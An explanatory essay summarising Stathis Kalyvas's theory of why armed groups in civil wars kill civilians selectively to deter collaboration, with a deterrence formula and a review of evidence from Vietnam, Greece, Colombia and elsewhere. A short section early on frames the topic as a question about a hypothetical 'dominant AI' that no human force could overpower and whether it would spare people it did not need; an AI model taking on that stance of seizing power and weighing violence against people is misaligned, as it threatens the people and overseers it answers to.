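# Selective violence as a deterrent and the need for civilian compliance

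## Violence against civilians in civil war and the question about AI

Armed groups in civil wars often kill particular people for helping the enemy, partly to deter others from doing the same. The Irish Republican Army (IRA), which fought to end British rule in Northern Ireland, killed Patrick Flood on these grounds in July 1990. Flood was 29 and a senior IRA member in Derry. His killers abducted, tortured and shot him, according to Derry Daily's *Details of police probe into Stakeknife put back by a day* (2016). RTÉ's *IRA Claim Killing of Patrick Flood* reported that the IRA claimed the killing and said it believed Flood was an informer. In *Concepts*, the first chapter of *The Logic of Violence in Civil War*, the political scientist Stathis Kalyvas (2006) quotes the journalist Kevin Toolis's account of the motive: Flood had become a police asset and "had to die to protect the IRA and deter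 other would-be informers".

That sentence describes two purposes. Killing a man to stop him passing on secrets is what Kalyvas calls a tactical use of violence. Killing him to deter others from doing the same is a strategic use, aimed at everyone who hears of his death. The IRA wanted anyone in Derry who was thinking of talking to the police to know that it might find out, and would kill them if it did.

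Whether Flood talked to the police is disputed. His family says he was a dedicated IRA man and never an informer. Derry Daily mentions claims that the British Army wanted him dead to stop his gun and bomb attacks. Freddie Scappaticci, who ran the IRA's unit for hunting informers, was allegedly working for the British Army.

Flood belonged to the organisation that killed him, but more often the victim is a villager. In the 1790s, rebels fighting the revolutionary republic in western France left the mutilated bodies of informers near republican-held towns. They hung a tag around each neck with the informer's name and the names of the people whose deaths they were avenging. In South Vietnam the Vietcong, the Communist-led insurgents, would shoot a couple of people in a hamlet whom they accused of cooperating with the Americans. An informant told the researcher Jeffrey Race, "After they kill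 a few people, the whole hamlet is afraid". Elsewhere killers have stuffed a victim's mouth with banknotes to warn anyone tempted by the other side's money. Kalyvas collects these cases to show that violence that looks frenzied is often intended as a message to the living.

### Civil wars and the people in them

Kalyvas defines a civil war as armed combat inside a recognised sovereign entity, usually a state, between parties that were subject to a common authority when the fighting began. Whatever the war's causes or aims, the definition covers most revolutions, sustained peasant insurrections, ethnic insurgencies and anticolonial uprisings. It also covers armed resistance to a foreign occupier, which is why much of the evidence comes from German-occupied Greece and American-occupied Iraq. It excludes riots, ordinary crime and small-scale banditry because they leave the state's authority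 largely intact.

An armed group is any organised force in a civil war, whether the state's army, a militia or a band of rebels. A civilian, in Kalyvas's usage, is anyone who is not a full-time member of an armed group. This is wider than the everyday sense, because it includes a farmer who carries messages for the rebels at night and a shopkeeper who serves in a part-time village guard.

In many civil wars there is no front line, and fighters and spies live among the population. Kalyvas (2006), in *A Theory of Irregular War I*, calls the difficulty of telling them from civilians the identification problem. An American officer on patrol in an Afghan village said, "Two out of 10 people here hate you and want to kill you", and the job is to work out which two. The problem is worst for governments and occupiers, whose soldiers wear uniforms while their opponents hide. The CIA estimated that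 American and allied forces in Vietnam carried out nearly two million small-unit operations between 1966 and 1968, and that fewer than one in a hundred made contact with the insurgents. Rebels face the problem too, since any neighbour may give them away. Between 1942 and 1944 the French resistance lost more people through betrayal in its own ranks than through German action.

Both sides therefore depend on what civilians do. Collaboration is the information, food, shelter, labour and recruits that civilians provide to an armed group. A former IRA man recalled that "the community fed us, hid us, opened their homes to us", and that the fighters would have been irrelevant without that help. "Collaboration" here doesn't imply treason, and it describes behaviour, whatever the helper privately prefers. Kalyvas has good reason to set private preferences aside, because war gives people strong motives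 to fake them. In the Vietnamese village of Hiep Hoa, a rice farmer could find himself playing the outraged peasant at a midnight Vietcong rally, watched by a Communist organiser, and voting in a government election the next morning, watched by the hamlet chief. The Vietcong reported that 90 per cent of the villagers actively supported the revolution, while the village chief reported that more than 95 per cent had voted, almost all of them for anti-Communists.

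An armed group would like everyone's complete and exclusive help. In practice it seeks active help from a few committed supporters and wants the rest, at the least, not to betray it.

Defecting from an armed group means collaborating with its rival. A villager who tells soldiers where a rebel sleeps is both collaborating with the army and defecting from the rebels. Defectors may change sides openly, as when a whole village sets up a militia against the rebels it used to feed, but armed groups seem to fear informing most. Informing is hard to detect because it is private, and very few informers can do great damage. The Vietcong were satisfied with one or two secret collaborators in a hamlet that the government controlled.

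Control is the extent to which an armed group has established exclusive rule over a territory. The government is in control where its troops and officials can move safely day and night. Rebels are in control where they can keep government troops out at all hours and the state can neither collect taxes nor draft young men. In contested areas, which fall between these two cases, the army may come through in the morning and the rebels after dark. Kalyvas argues that control tends to produce collaboration, even from people who would have preferred the other side.

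### Selective and indiscriminate violence

Kalyvas calls an armed group's violence selective when the group tries to establish individual guilt and chooses its victims for what they did or are believed to have done. He calls it indiscriminate when the group assigns guilt to a whole category of people, by place, family, ethnicity or some other association, and kills members of it regardless of what they did. The German command in occupied Greece openly announced a policy of indiscriminate violence. If it could not find the guilty, it would target people with no connection to the deed, who "nevertheless are to be regarded as co-responsible". More than once in Athens, after someone had killed a German soldier, a patrol went to the spot, arrested the first fifty people who came down the street and shot them.

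Some cases are hard to classify as either selective or indiscriminate. In 1953 the Mau Mau, insurgents against British rule in Kenya, attacked the village of Lari, killing seventy-four men and wounding another fifty. Reports at the time called the massacre indiscriminate. The historian David Anderson later found that the attackers had gone to chosen homesteads, looking for the families of chiefs, headmen, councillors and militia leaders, and had left the neighbours alone. Kalyvas cites Lari as violence wrongly labelled indiscriminate. That seems only half right, since a headman's relative is guilty only by association. Kalyvas allows in a footnote that violence can discriminate by individual, locality or nation, but he keeps the two-way division because he thinks the essential difference is between targeting individuals and targeting any group.

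Selective violence can kill people on the scale of a war. Kalyvas cites an estimate that the Vietcong selectively assassinated as many as 50,000 people in a decade and a half, which at the upper figure is about nine people a day. Each of those deaths may have followed from an accusation against one named person.

A killing is selective if the killers target an individual for something they believe that person did, even if they are wrong. Armed groups get much of their information from neighbours, who may be settling a quarrel over land or a marriage. The historian Peter Hart compared the IRA's killings of alleged informers between 1916 and 1923 with British records, and concluded that very few of the victims had informed and that most of the real informers escaped suspicion. Some groups knowingly accept such errors. Some Vietnamese insurgents had a slogan that it was better to kill by mistake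 than to release by mistake.

Selective violence is not necessarily just, even when the victims did what they were accused of. In the Spanish sierra in 1936, troops of both sides demanded food and other help from the villages and killed several people who refused. These killings were selective because the victims died for something they had themselves done. Another example is the Colombian practice of executing suspected collaborators on the spot because trying them or holding them captive would be inconvenient.

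### Why armed groups rely on threats

An armed group that could keep a permanent garrison in every village would have much less need to frighten anyone, because it could watch people directly and keep its enemies out. Hardly any group has enough men to do this. In a 43,000-square-mile area of the occupied Soviet Union with more than 1,500 villages and collective farms, the German army had fewer than 1,700 men for security duties and assigned only 300 of them to active operations against the partisans. A Pakistani officer who served in Bangladesh in 1971 calculated that the army needed 375,640 men to deal with the insurgency there, but it had only 41,060. Even the United States, with far greater resources, had too few men in Vietnam, where its commander, General William Westmoreland, said that a permanent presence in every district would have taken "literally millions of men". A force that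 comes and goes achieves little. A South Vietnamese official complained that the Vietcong could destroy two years of the government's work in a single night. Kalyvas, who assembles these figures, adds that states hold the same territory with far fewer resources in peacetime. They need more in a civil war because a rival is ready to move in whenever the soldiers leave.

Rebels are usually weaker still. They may dominate hills and forests, but they can rarely hold a town against a regular army, and they cannot protect every village that feeds them. So each side must govern many people whom it cannot watch and whom its enemy can reach.

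Threats help armed groups make up for a shortage of troops. A patrol influences a village only while it is there, but villagers remember what happened to an informer after the patrol has gone, and this takes the killers very little effort. This is deterrence, which means preventing an act by making people expect punishment for it. Kalyvas argues that the shortage of troops makes effective violence so valuable to armed groups, and that violence must be selective to be effective, because a threat gives people a reason to obey only if obeying keeps them safe.

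### The question about a dominant AI

A dominant AI is an AI system, or a group of AI systems acting together, that no human force or rival AI can overpower. No such system exists. The question is whom one would harm if it were willing to use violence at all. Asking this is not a prediction that anyone will build such a system, or that it would want to hurt anybody.

Such a system would be in a very different position from the armed groups described above. Each group had an enemy it could not easily defeat and needed something from the civilians around it, if only their silence. That need appears to explain much of the care that armed groups take in choosing victims. It is unclear how much of that care would remain without it.

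Selective killing can deter people from helping an enemy. Deterrence matters to those who need other people to comply with their demands, even if the only demand is to stay out of the way. A dominant AI may not need anyone's compliance, and the question is whether it would then lack deterrence as a reason to spare people who had done nothing against it.

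## How selective killing deters collaboration

Selective killing deters collaboration through several steps. An armed group learns, or believes, that someone has helped the enemy, and kills that person. The neighbours hear about the death and form a view of why it happened, and some who might have helped the enemy decide not to. Any of these steps can fail. The group may never learn who helped the enemy, it may kill the wrong person, or the neighbours may draw a lesson it did not intend.

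### How the group finds out

An armed group in full control of a village can often see for itself who is helping the other side. Elsewhere it depends on others for this information. Kalyvas finds most of the possible sources poor. Photographs and captured documents are hard to interpret. Paid informers cost a lot and stand out in the countryside. Torture tends to produce false confessions, though he admits that hard evidence is lacking and that nobody would use torture if it always failed. Armed groups rely mostly on denunciation, in which a civilian gives them a neighbour's name. Armed groups and civilians therefore produce selective violence together.

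Some people denounce a neighbour out of loyalty to a cause and others to settle a score. A spiteful accusation can still be true. In Norway the Germans burned the village of Telavaag and deported all its men after learning, correctly, that British agents were passing through. Their source was a woman who had not received her share of the coffee and other goods the agents brought. False accusations are common too. American officers in Iraq estimated that one of a hundred tips from Iraqi intelligence had worked out.

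Denouncing someone is dangerous because the victim's family may name the denouncer to the other side. A Greek villager told Kalyvas that he had never reported the leftists who caused his uncle's death because partisans were still roaming around the village. Kalyvas models this as a game between two villagers. In his example, each values the death of a local enemy at 33 and his own life at 100. A villager will then denounce his enemy only if the chance of fatal retaliation is below about one in three.

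That chance depends on who controls the area. Where one side dominates but its rival still has some access, there are real defectors to report, and people can report them fairly safely. Where the sides are equally strong, neither can protect a denouncer, so people keep quiet. Where one side has complete control, hardly anyone defects and most accusations are probably false. Kalyvas therefore expects selective killing mainly where one side dominates without complete control. He expects little of it in the most evenly contested places, a surprising prediction that he then tests.

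### The victim and the audience

Coercive violence often harms one person in order to influence another. Kalyvas uses an example from the philosopher Onora O'Neill in which someone tortures a child to make her father reveal where a third person is hiding. The child doesn't know, so only the father can comply. He is therefore the target of the violence, although the child is its victim. Similarly, when an armed group kills an informer as a warning, the targets are all the other people who might inform.

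Killing an informer to stop a leak can work tactically even if nobody else learns of it. To serve the strategic purpose of deterring others, the killing must be public. Patrick Flood's death could warn other people only if they knew that he was dead and believed they knew why. The Vietcong told people why a victim had been killed by pinning a "death notice" to the body, listing the alleged crimes. Killing the wrong man fails tactically because the leak continues, but it may still frighten the real informer, who has no way of knowing how close the killers came to identifying him.

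An armed group can deter collaboration by killing a few well-chosen people. A British agent in occupied Greece reported in 1944 that the partisans specialised in finding "the one man whose death or disappearance" would keep a whole area more or less docile. Kalyvas points out that successful terror implies low levels of violence, because a group rarely has to carry out a threat that people believe. The number of people an armed group kills is therefore a poor measure of how much the population fears it.

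### The civilian's choice as a formula

The philosopher Jeremy Bentham wrote that the profit of a crime urges a person towards it and the pain of the punishment holds him back, so he commits the crime if the profit is greater. This account of deterrence needs one addition in a civil war, where people who have done nothing may also be punished.

Suppose a villager is deciding whether to carry messages for the rebels, and the army kills people for doing so. Let b be what she would gain by helping, whether in money, safety or the satisfaction of serving a cause. Let L be her loss if the army kills her. The chance that the army kills her is p if she helps the rebels and q if she stays out of it. Helping is then worth b − pL to her, and abstaining is worth −qL. She does better to abstain when

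(p − q)L > b

The left-hand side is the extra danger that comes from helping. The total danger, however great, does not appear in the formula. With b = 10 and L = 100, three situations give very different results:

| Situation | p | q | (p − q)L | Does it deter when b = 10? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective violence | 0.20 | 0.02 | 18 | Yes |
| Indiscriminate violence | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | No |
| Indiscriminate violence, and the rebels protect their helpers | 0.12 | 0.20 | −8 | No, and helping is safer |

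The numbers are invented, and only their relative sizes matter. In the first situation, the villager faces a one-in-five chance of death if she helps the rebels and a one-in-fifty chance if she does not, and the added risk outweighs what they can offer her. In the second, she is in as much danger at home as she would be carrying messages, so she may as well take the 10. In the third, the rebels warn their helpers of raids and hide them, which makes helpers safer than people who stay out of the war, so she would be wise to join them even if she cared nothing for their cause.

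With these values, deterrence requires a gap of more than ten percentage points between p and q. An army can lose that gap by killing more people. If it extends its raids so that p rises from 0.20 to 0.30 but q rises from 0.02 to 0.22, helping the rebels becomes more dangerous, but the left-hand side falls from 18 to 8 and the threat no longer deters. A devoted supporter whose b is 30 will carry the messages even in the first situation, because 30 exceeds 18.

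Kalyvas uses a slightly different condition in his model. People will not defect when pu > (1 − p)i, where i is the reward for defecting and u is the harm a defector suffers if the group catches him. A defector gets the reward only if he escapes, and the condition leaves out the danger to someone who stays out. With the values above, the condition gives 20 > 8 for both selective and indiscriminate violence. His case against indiscriminate violence depends on the danger to people who comply, which he discusses elsewhere. The earlier formula includes q to account for that danger.

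Both versions assume that civilians can judge risks reasonably well. Kalyvas concedes that psychological experiments give reason to doubt this, and that people tend to underestimate how long a civil war will last and how often control will change hands. He replies that the urge to survive can be a powerful corrective, which is plausible but hard to check.

### Why assurance matters as much as the threat

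A deterrent threat includes a promise that those who comply will not be harmed. This promise is called assurance, and a low q represents it in the formula. Raising p by ten points increases deterrence exactly as much as lowering q by ten points.

The German occupation of Poland shows what happens without assurance. The sociologist Jan Gross, on whom Kalyvas draws, found that Poles soon learned they were exposed to violence whether or not they tried to meet German demands. Members of the resistance were in some ways safer than people outside it. They often had better identity papers and had prepared answers to the usual police questions. If the Germans caught them in a round-up, the organisation might get them out or give their families money for bribes. People outside the resistance took fewer precautions because they assumed the police would release them after a few days, once their innocence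 was clear, and this assumption often proved fatal. The Polish case is close to the third situation in the table.

Assuring civilians that they will be safe if they comply is expensive because it takes information to know whom to spare. South Vietnam's army and its American backers often did not spend the money to gather it. An American adviser said the forces in his province had fired half a million dollars' worth of howitzer shells in a month at targets nobody had observed. The province's whole budget for gathering information was $300.

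A group that wants active help must also protect people from its enemy. In Bangladesh in 1971, a volunteer guided a Pakistani army column to a rebel hideout, then came home to find his three sons dead and his daughter kidnapped. The army had not harmed him, but it had left his family unprotected from the rebels. Robert Thompson, a British expert on counterinsurgency, advised governments not to involve villagers on their side in any area the government could not hold afterwards, because this was "merely asking them to commit suicide".

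### When people only believe that the killing is selective

Villagers act on what they believe p and q to be, so the formula should use those beliefs. Suppose the group makes so many mistakes that the true figures are p = 0.20 and q = 0.15. The real extra danger from helping the rival is then 5, too little to deter anyone whose b is 10. But if villagers think that innocent people run a risk of only 0.02, they will behave as in the first row of the table.

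Selective violence often seems to deter collaboration even when it hits many of the wrong people. Peter Hart found that few of the IRA's victims had informed, and a British intelligence report of 1921 said that all but one had told the British nothing. The British nevertheless judged the IRA's campaign against informers highly effective. Kalyvas makes the same point about the Phoenix program, the campaign to kill, jail or win over the Vietcong's organisers in South Vietnam, which observers describe as both inaccurate and effective. He found the same pattern in his own research in Greece.

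His explanation is that people usually cannot tell whether a victim was guilty. Helping the enemy is secret, so even close neighbours may not know. People who know that the group has agents in the village tend to assume it had a reason for the killing. An Algerian recalled that when the FLN, the movement fighting for independence from France, killed people they knew, nobody would have thought the victims were traitors, "But they must have been, since the FLN executed them." In Colombia, people said that a murdered neighbour must have been guilty of something. Shining Path, the Maoist insurgents in Peru, encouraged such thinking with the slogan that the party had "a thousand eyes and a thousand ears".

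There are limits to how far a group can rely on appearing selective. The victim's family may know the truth, although fear usually keeps them quiet and other people tend to discount what they say. If a group kills one of its own well-known supporters, everyone can see the mistake. Local agents help prevent such mistakes. The sociologist Diego Gambetta suggested to Kalyvas that the best strategy would be to kill at random while appearing to select. Kalyvas doubts that this is practical, because a credible pretence requires a network of agents, which takes substantial resources to set up and will produce some correct names anyway. Even when a group does choose its victims carefully, people who think the killings are random have no more reason to obey than if they really were random.

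### Why indiscriminate violence backfires

Armed groups that punish whole villages often mean to deter as well. In March 1944 the Germans in Greece announced that they would hang three residents of the nearest village after any act of sabotage, unless someone handed over the saboteurs within forty-eight hours or the villagers could prove that they had actively discouraged the act. They told Greeks that they had a duty of self-preservation to report any planned sabotage at once. Groups that make such threats expect innocent people to restrain or betray the guilty, or the guilty to stop to spare the innocent. Kalyvas argues that this usually fails in civil wars, for five reasons.

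Such punishment makes people angry. A Guatemalan peasant said that fear of the army turned into anger because it was persecuting people who had done nothing wrong. In Darfur, in western Sudan, a 13-year-old fighter told a reporter that he had joined the rebels because the other side had killed his father. In the formula, revenge becomes part of b, so each killing increases the gain from helping the rival.

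The incentives are also unclear. In Kenya, British troops often shot men who denied having taken the Mau Mau oath or clubbed them on the head, so it became dangerous not to confess. In occupied Serbia, the Germans set a quota of a hundred Serbs for each German killed, and many commanders filled it by killing Jewish men who were already in prison. On one occasion, troops who were mostly Austrian shot Jewish refugees from Austria in reprisal for an attack by Serbian partisans. The refugees could not have avoided this punishment by leaving the partisans alone. Armies make matters worse when they raid a village and leave, because anyone who wanted to cooperate with them would then be unprotected from the rebels.

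Indiscriminate violence can even fall most heavily on the loyal and the uninvolved, because they see no reason to run. In 1944 an Italian Fascist near Parma welcomed German soldiers at his door. They asked for his papers, and when he brought out his identity card they shot him in front of his children. A Greek villager recalled that the Germans caught precisely the men who had nothing to do with the partisans, because the others usually slept outside the village. In El Mozote, El Salvador, where the army massacred hundreds of people in 1981, about 70 per cent of the inhabitants had left beforehand. The anthropologist Leigh Binford concluded that those who stayed were the least politically committed. In such cases q may be higher than p before the rebels have done anything to protect their helpers.

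Rebels also gain because people who might have left the fighting to others now need protection, which the rebels can provide. A Salvadoran insurgent said he joined because in those days "not to go meant getting killed". In China, Communists fighting the Japanese taught peasants how to run for shelter during raids, which took discipline the peasants could hardly have achieved alone. Rebels can withhold protection as well. The Vietcong punished tax evaders by sending them for "reeducation" to hamlets that the government was shelling.

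The last reason is that armies overrate the ties between rebels and civilians. Reprisals can work only if the people who suffer them have some influence over the fighters, as they sometimes do. The Norwegian resistance decided against aggressive tactics in 1943 because of what the Germans would do to the population, and Kalyvas found a few Greek villages that persuaded the partisans to leave the Germans alone. Other villages had no such influence. In April 1944 the people of Malandreni, in southern Greece, learned that partisans planned to ambush a German officer on his way there. When the secretary of the village's Communist Party branch asked his regional superior to cancel the ambush, the superior asked him whether he represented the Germans.

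Kalyvas calls the claim that indiscriminate violence is counterproductive a conjecture. He cites many supporting cases from many countries, but most are anecdotes, and nobody knows how many people in each place would have joined the rebels without the reprisals. Some evidence points the other way. One Vietcong organiser said that his movement was strongest in villages the government had not shelled and grew weaker where shelling was frequent. Statistical studies have to make the comparison that anecdotes lack, between places that suffered such violence and similar places that did not.

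### Why a rival makes the difference

Most of these mechanisms work only if the army has a rival that people can turn to. Without a rival, an army may still kill its own supporters, but the survivors cannot change sides. People can get protection only from a group able to provide it, and anger leads to armed resistance only where an organisation can make use of it. Armed leftists in Argentina deliberately tried to provoke the army into indiscriminate violence, expecting this to start a revolution. The army did terrorise the country, but it also destroyed the leftists, and the population had no credible alternative.

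In Kalyvas's model, an armed group uses violence when the benefit exceeds the cost, and much of the cost is the people whom the violence drives to the enemy. How many go depends on whether they can reach the enemy and whether they think compliance is futile. Kalyvas therefore predicts that if rebels cannot protect civilians, the civilians will side with the government even when its violence is indiscriminate. If the rebels can protect them, indiscriminate government violence will drive them to the rebels. If the rebels offer protection and the government is selective, the outcome could go either way.

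Kalyvas's best example comes from northern Greece. In October 1941, after a small new band of partisans had killed some German soldiers, German troops burned the villages of Ano Kerdilia and Kato Kerdilia and shot all 207 of their male inhabitants. Men in the surrounding villages responded by forming militias, with German permission, to keep the partisans out, and they caught a few and handed them over. A niece of the partisan leader told Kalyvas that the people of Kerdilia had wanted to skin her uncle alive. Resistance in the area faded away that winter. Reprisals failed to have this effect in Yugoslavia in 1941 and in Greece in 1943–44. Kalyvas attributes the difference to the strength of the rebels, who by then could protect civilians and carry out killings themselves. The comparison is useful, but it cannot completely isolate that cause. By 1944, for instance, Germany was plainly losing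 the war, which gave Greeks another reason not to side with it.

Guatemala in the 1980s fits the same pattern. The army massacred villagers on a large scale, and people who had been helping the guerrillas stopped because the guerrillas could not keep them alive. Kalyvas (2004) had already argued in *The Paradox of Terrorism in Civil War* that indiscriminate violence is more likely when one side is far stronger than the other. It takes far fewer resources than selective violence, and a weak enemy can do little to make the stronger side regret it.

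Kalyvas allows that random violence may work for a dictator who has no rival. In the formula, b then falls to zero, since there is nobody to help, and no one can lower p. Neither obedience nor anything else brings safety. Greek psychiatrists who studied the effects of German terror in Athens found most people paralysed by the daily expectation of an "unpredictable and unknown misfortune". Unless someone offers a way out, such fear can lead to complete passivity. Kalyvas quotes a Mozambican man who said that "when there is only one force, they can do anything they please". With two forces, the man explained, each has to behave more responsibly, because people can turn to the other for protection.

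There is less evidence for the claim about dictators than for the claim about civil wars. Kalyvas makes the point in half a sentence, citing two earlier writers, and his own cases come almost entirely from wars in which a rival existed. He comes closest to testing it in places such as Kerdilia, where the rival was very weak.

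## Evidence that selective killing deters and indiscriminate killing backfires

Researchers can test Kalyvas's claims that selective killing deters people from helping the enemy and that indiscriminate killing drives them to help the enemy where it can protect them. Siroky and Dzutsati write that scholars and strategists generally agree that selective violence is more effective. Most work on selective killing is about where it happens, while the best work on indiscriminate killing is about what happened afterwards in the places it hit.

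### Why deterrence is hard to measure

Successful deterrence is hard to observe, because a villager who considers informing and then keeps quiet leaves no trace, and the armed group has no reason to kill her. Suppose a group kills one in five of the people who inform on it. In a village where people take the threat seriously, five inform and one dies. In another village of the same size, where people don't, a hundred inform and twenty die. Anyone comparing the two villages would find more informing where there was more killing, and might conclude that killing encourages it.

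Interviews can mislead in a similar way. Much of the evidence that brutality creates rebels comes from people who joined a rebellion after soldiers had harmed them or their families. Lyall (2009), in *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?*, notes that this evidence omits everyone who considered joining but decided against it. For each new rebel, an unknown number of others may have stayed home out of fear.

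Armed groups also don't choose at random where to use violence. *Aerial Bombing and Counterinsurgency in the Vietnam War* (Kocher, Pepinsky and Kalyvas, 2011) gives figures for South Vietnamese hamlets, the clusters of houses that make up a village. In September 1969 American aircraft struck near 289 of the 709 hamlets that the Vietcong had fully controlled in July, but near only 10 of the 1,103 that the government had fully controlled. If the Vietcong were stronger in the bombed hamlets than in the others at the end of the year, this might be only because pilots had struck where the Vietcong were already strong.

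Lyall gives the example of Liakhovo, a Russian village that the Germans occupied in 1941. After partisans destroyed a German convoy, German soldiers razed the village with tanks, and the number of partisan bands in the region then rose from 39 to 74. The historian Alexander Hill, who collected the figures, found that the number rose because partisans had split their bands in half, as German violence had made it too dangerous to gather in large groups. He concluded that the repression, rather than backfiring, held the partisans down until autumn 1943, when it became clear that the war was turning against Germany.

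Even if informing really falls after a killing, deterrence may not be the cause. People who were killed can no longer inform, and others may have fled. This is called incapacitation, which prevents an act by removing the ability to do it and doesn't depend on fear. A study has to rule out incapacitation to show deterrence.

### Where selective killing happens

In *Empirics II*, the online edition of a chapter from his 2006 book, Kalyvas (2012) tests his theory of selective violence mainly in the Argolid, a region of southern Greece, during the Greek civil war. He compared villages under different degrees of control, using interviews, judicial archives and published histories. Most villages fit his prediction that selective killing peaks where one side dominates without complete control, and he discusses the few that do not.

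The same research showed how easily people overlook selective killing. By Kalyvas's count, it accounted for 49.86 per cent of civilian deaths in the Argolid, and indiscriminate killing for the rest. Yet the best history of the region is full of accounts of indiscriminate violence, presumably because a massacre is easier to notice than a series of single deaths. The main limits of the Argolid study are that it covers one region in one war and relies on what people remembered and were willing to say decades later.

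Kalyvas and Kocher (2009), in *The Dynamics of Violence in Vietnam*, tested the theory on a much larger dataset, the Hamlet Evaluation System, in which American officers living in each district answered standard questions about every hamlet, including how active the Vietcong were there. Kalyvas (2012), in *Micro-Level Studies of Violence in Civil War*, reports that the Vietcong killed selectively much more often in hamlets they mostly controlled than in hamlets that they fully controlled, that were contested, or that were on the government's side. He adds that the government and the Americans bombed and shelled most heavily where Vietcong control was complete. Kocher and colleagues found that aircraft hit these hamlets about ten times as often as those under full government control and about four times as often as the most contested ones.

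These two studies support Kalyvas's account of where armed groups kill, but they do not show that the killing changed what anyone did. An armed group needs somebody to name its victims, so it would kill most often where people could safely denounce a neighbour, even if the deaths frightened nobody. The lack of killing in places under full control is also ambiguous. Earlier deaths may have scared people into loyalty, or the enemy may have been too far away for anyone to help it. Kalyvas limits his 2012 review to the dynamics of violence and leaves its effects to other research.

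In 1935 the historian Donald Greer mapped the executions of the Terror, the French revolutionary government's campaign against its enemies in 1793–94. Most took place in Paris, near the frontiers and in regions in revolt, where the government had most to fear. Greer concluded that the Terror was a political weapon and more than an outburst of intolerance. The map is better evidence of what the government was trying to do than of deterrence, because it can't show whether the executions stopped anyone from rebelling.

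### Colombia, the Palestinian territories and Vietnam

Later studies found selective killing in places where Kalyvas's model predicts little of it. In one of them, Gonzalo Vargas studied Barrancabermeja, a Colombian city where right-wing paramilitaries took neighbourhood after neighbourhood from two left-wing rebel groups, the ELN and the FARC. He compared neighbourhoods under different degrees of control and found that violence became more selective as the fight went on, as the model predicts. But the paramilitaries also killed selectively in areas that the rebels nearly controlled. They got their information mainly from rebels who had changed sides, so they had less need for civilians to denounce their neighbours.

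The paramilitaries also killed more people than expected in areas they already held. Vargas links these deaths to a protection racket, the trade in stolen petrol, "social cleansing" and the enforcement of new rules of conduct. Some of these killings could still have been meant to deter people from breaking the paramilitaries' rules or refusing to pay them, rather than from helping the rebels. The rebels killed relatively few people selectively and relied more on kidnapping and seizing property, which death counts leave out. Vargas's data cover a single city and show who used which kind of violence and where, but not how many residents stopped helping the other side because of it.

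Ravi Bhavnani, Dan Miodownik and Hyun Jin Choi found a similar pattern in the West Bank and Gaza, where Israel used selective violence more in areas that Palestinian factions largely controlled than in areas where its own control was incomplete. Kalyvas's model assumes that the two sides have roughly comparable power. The three researchers could explain their result by assuming instead that one side was far stronger and could get the information it needed to kill selectively deep inside its opponent's territory.

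Rex Douglass studied why selective violence seemed relatively ineffective in Vietnam, which is itself a problem for the simple claim that selective killing deters. He found that the government obtained information even in contested and Vietcong-held areas, where people should have been too afraid of the Vietcong to talk. Communities that gave more information suffered more selective violence and less indiscriminate violence, which is one of the few findings in the review about what civilians did. Douglass suggests that the threat of random attack pushed people to give names. The finding suggests that indiscriminate violence can sometimes get compliance, provided that those who comply can expect less of it. However, the causation could also run the other way, since an army that already has good information has less reason to bomb.

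### What bombing did in South Vietnam

Research on bombing comes closer to measuring an effect. Bombing in Vietnam was indiscriminate in Kalyvas's sense, because a pilot could aim at a hamlet but not pick out the Vietcong supporters in it. Kocher and colleagues studied more than 10,000 hamlets across South Vietnam. They recorded who controlled each one in July 1969, whether aircraft struck within two kilometres of it in September, and who controlled it in December. The control scale ran from 1 (full government control) to 5 (full Vietcong control).

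The government gained ground between July and December, but it gained less in hamlets that had been bombed. Among hamlets that the Vietcong moderately controlled in July, 50 per cent of those not bombed in September had become contested or government-controlled by December, compared with 39 per cent of those bombed. Where the Vietcong had started with full control, they kept it in 74 per cent of the bombed hamlets and 51 per cent of those not bombed.

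This comparison accounts for who controlled the hamlet beforehand, but bombed hamlets may have differed in other ways. Kocher and colleagues therefore matched each one with unbombed hamlets that had similar population, wealth, terrain, distance from a border, and earlier control of both the hamlet and the surrounding district. Bombing still made a fully Vietcong-controlled hamlet about 13 percentage points more likely to stay that way. It made a moderately government-controlled hamlet about 10 points less likely to stay in that category, mostly because such hamlets moved towards the Vietcong. Matching can't account for unrecorded differences, and Kocher and colleagues name ground fighting as the most worrying of these.

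They also tried an instrumental variable, which affects how much bombing a place gets but affects the outcome only through the bombing. Their instruments were Vietcong control in July and in August. This method works only if, after adjusting for control in September, control in those months influenced control in December only through the bombing. That is hard to believe, because the Vietcong may have been more deeply organised in a hamlet they had held all summer than its September rating showed. The instruments passed a standard statistical test, but the test mainly checks whether the two agree, and they would probably share this fault.

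The size of the estimates is another reason for caution. In the version that treats each hamlet as either bombed or not, the estimated effect of bombing is a shift of 9.2 points towards the Vietcong on a scale only four points long. An effect that large is impossible, although its direction may be right.

Dell and Querubin (2017), in *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention*, criticise these instruments and use a much better source of variation. From late 1969, a computer turned the answers to 169 questions about each hamlet into a security grade, rounding scores to whole numbers along the way, so 4.4999 became 4 and 4.5001 became 5. Air force planners saw only the final grade and used it as one factor in deciding where to bomb. Nearly identical hamlets could therefore get different grades, and the one with the worse grade was more likely to be hit. Dell and Querubin found the old formulas,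 recalculated the unrounded scores and compared hamlets just below each threshold with hamlets just above it.

The hamlets on either side of a threshold had been similar beforehand in both bombing and Vietcong activity. During the pilot stage in 1969, when the computer produced grades but nobody sent them to the planners, falling below a threshold made no difference to later bombing, as one would expect if the grade itself influenced the planners.

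Bombing strengthened the Vietcong and weakened the government. The estimates below show the effect, in percentage points, of going from no strikes to the average level of bombing.

| Outcome | Estimated effect of average bombing |
|---|---|
| Vietcong guerrilla squad in the village | +27 |
| Vietcong political organisation active | +25 |
| Vietcong attack on local forces, officials or civilians | +9 |
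| Local government collects taxes | −25 |
| Access to a primary school | −16 |
| Participation in non-communist civic groups | −13 |

The first row is the most informative, because guerrilla squads consisted of part-time fighters from the village itself. On average 38 per cent of villages had a squad, so an increase of 27 points is very large. That figure is partly an extrapolation, because falling just below a threshold raised the share of months with strikes by only 4.4 points over the rest of the American war, against an average of 26 per cent. The estimate for average bombing therefore multiplies the difference between the two groups of hamlets by about six, which assumes that each extra month of strikes does roughly the same harm.

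The estimates apply to hamlets where the grade affected whether planners bombed. Planners who had good information about an important target would have bombed it whatever its grade, so the results are weak evidence about well-informed strikes. Dell and Querubin also note that officials collected no data for hamlets under Vietcong control, which were about 3 per cent of the total. The results don't show why people turned to the Vietcong, because anger, the need for protection and the loss of schools would all produce similar figures.

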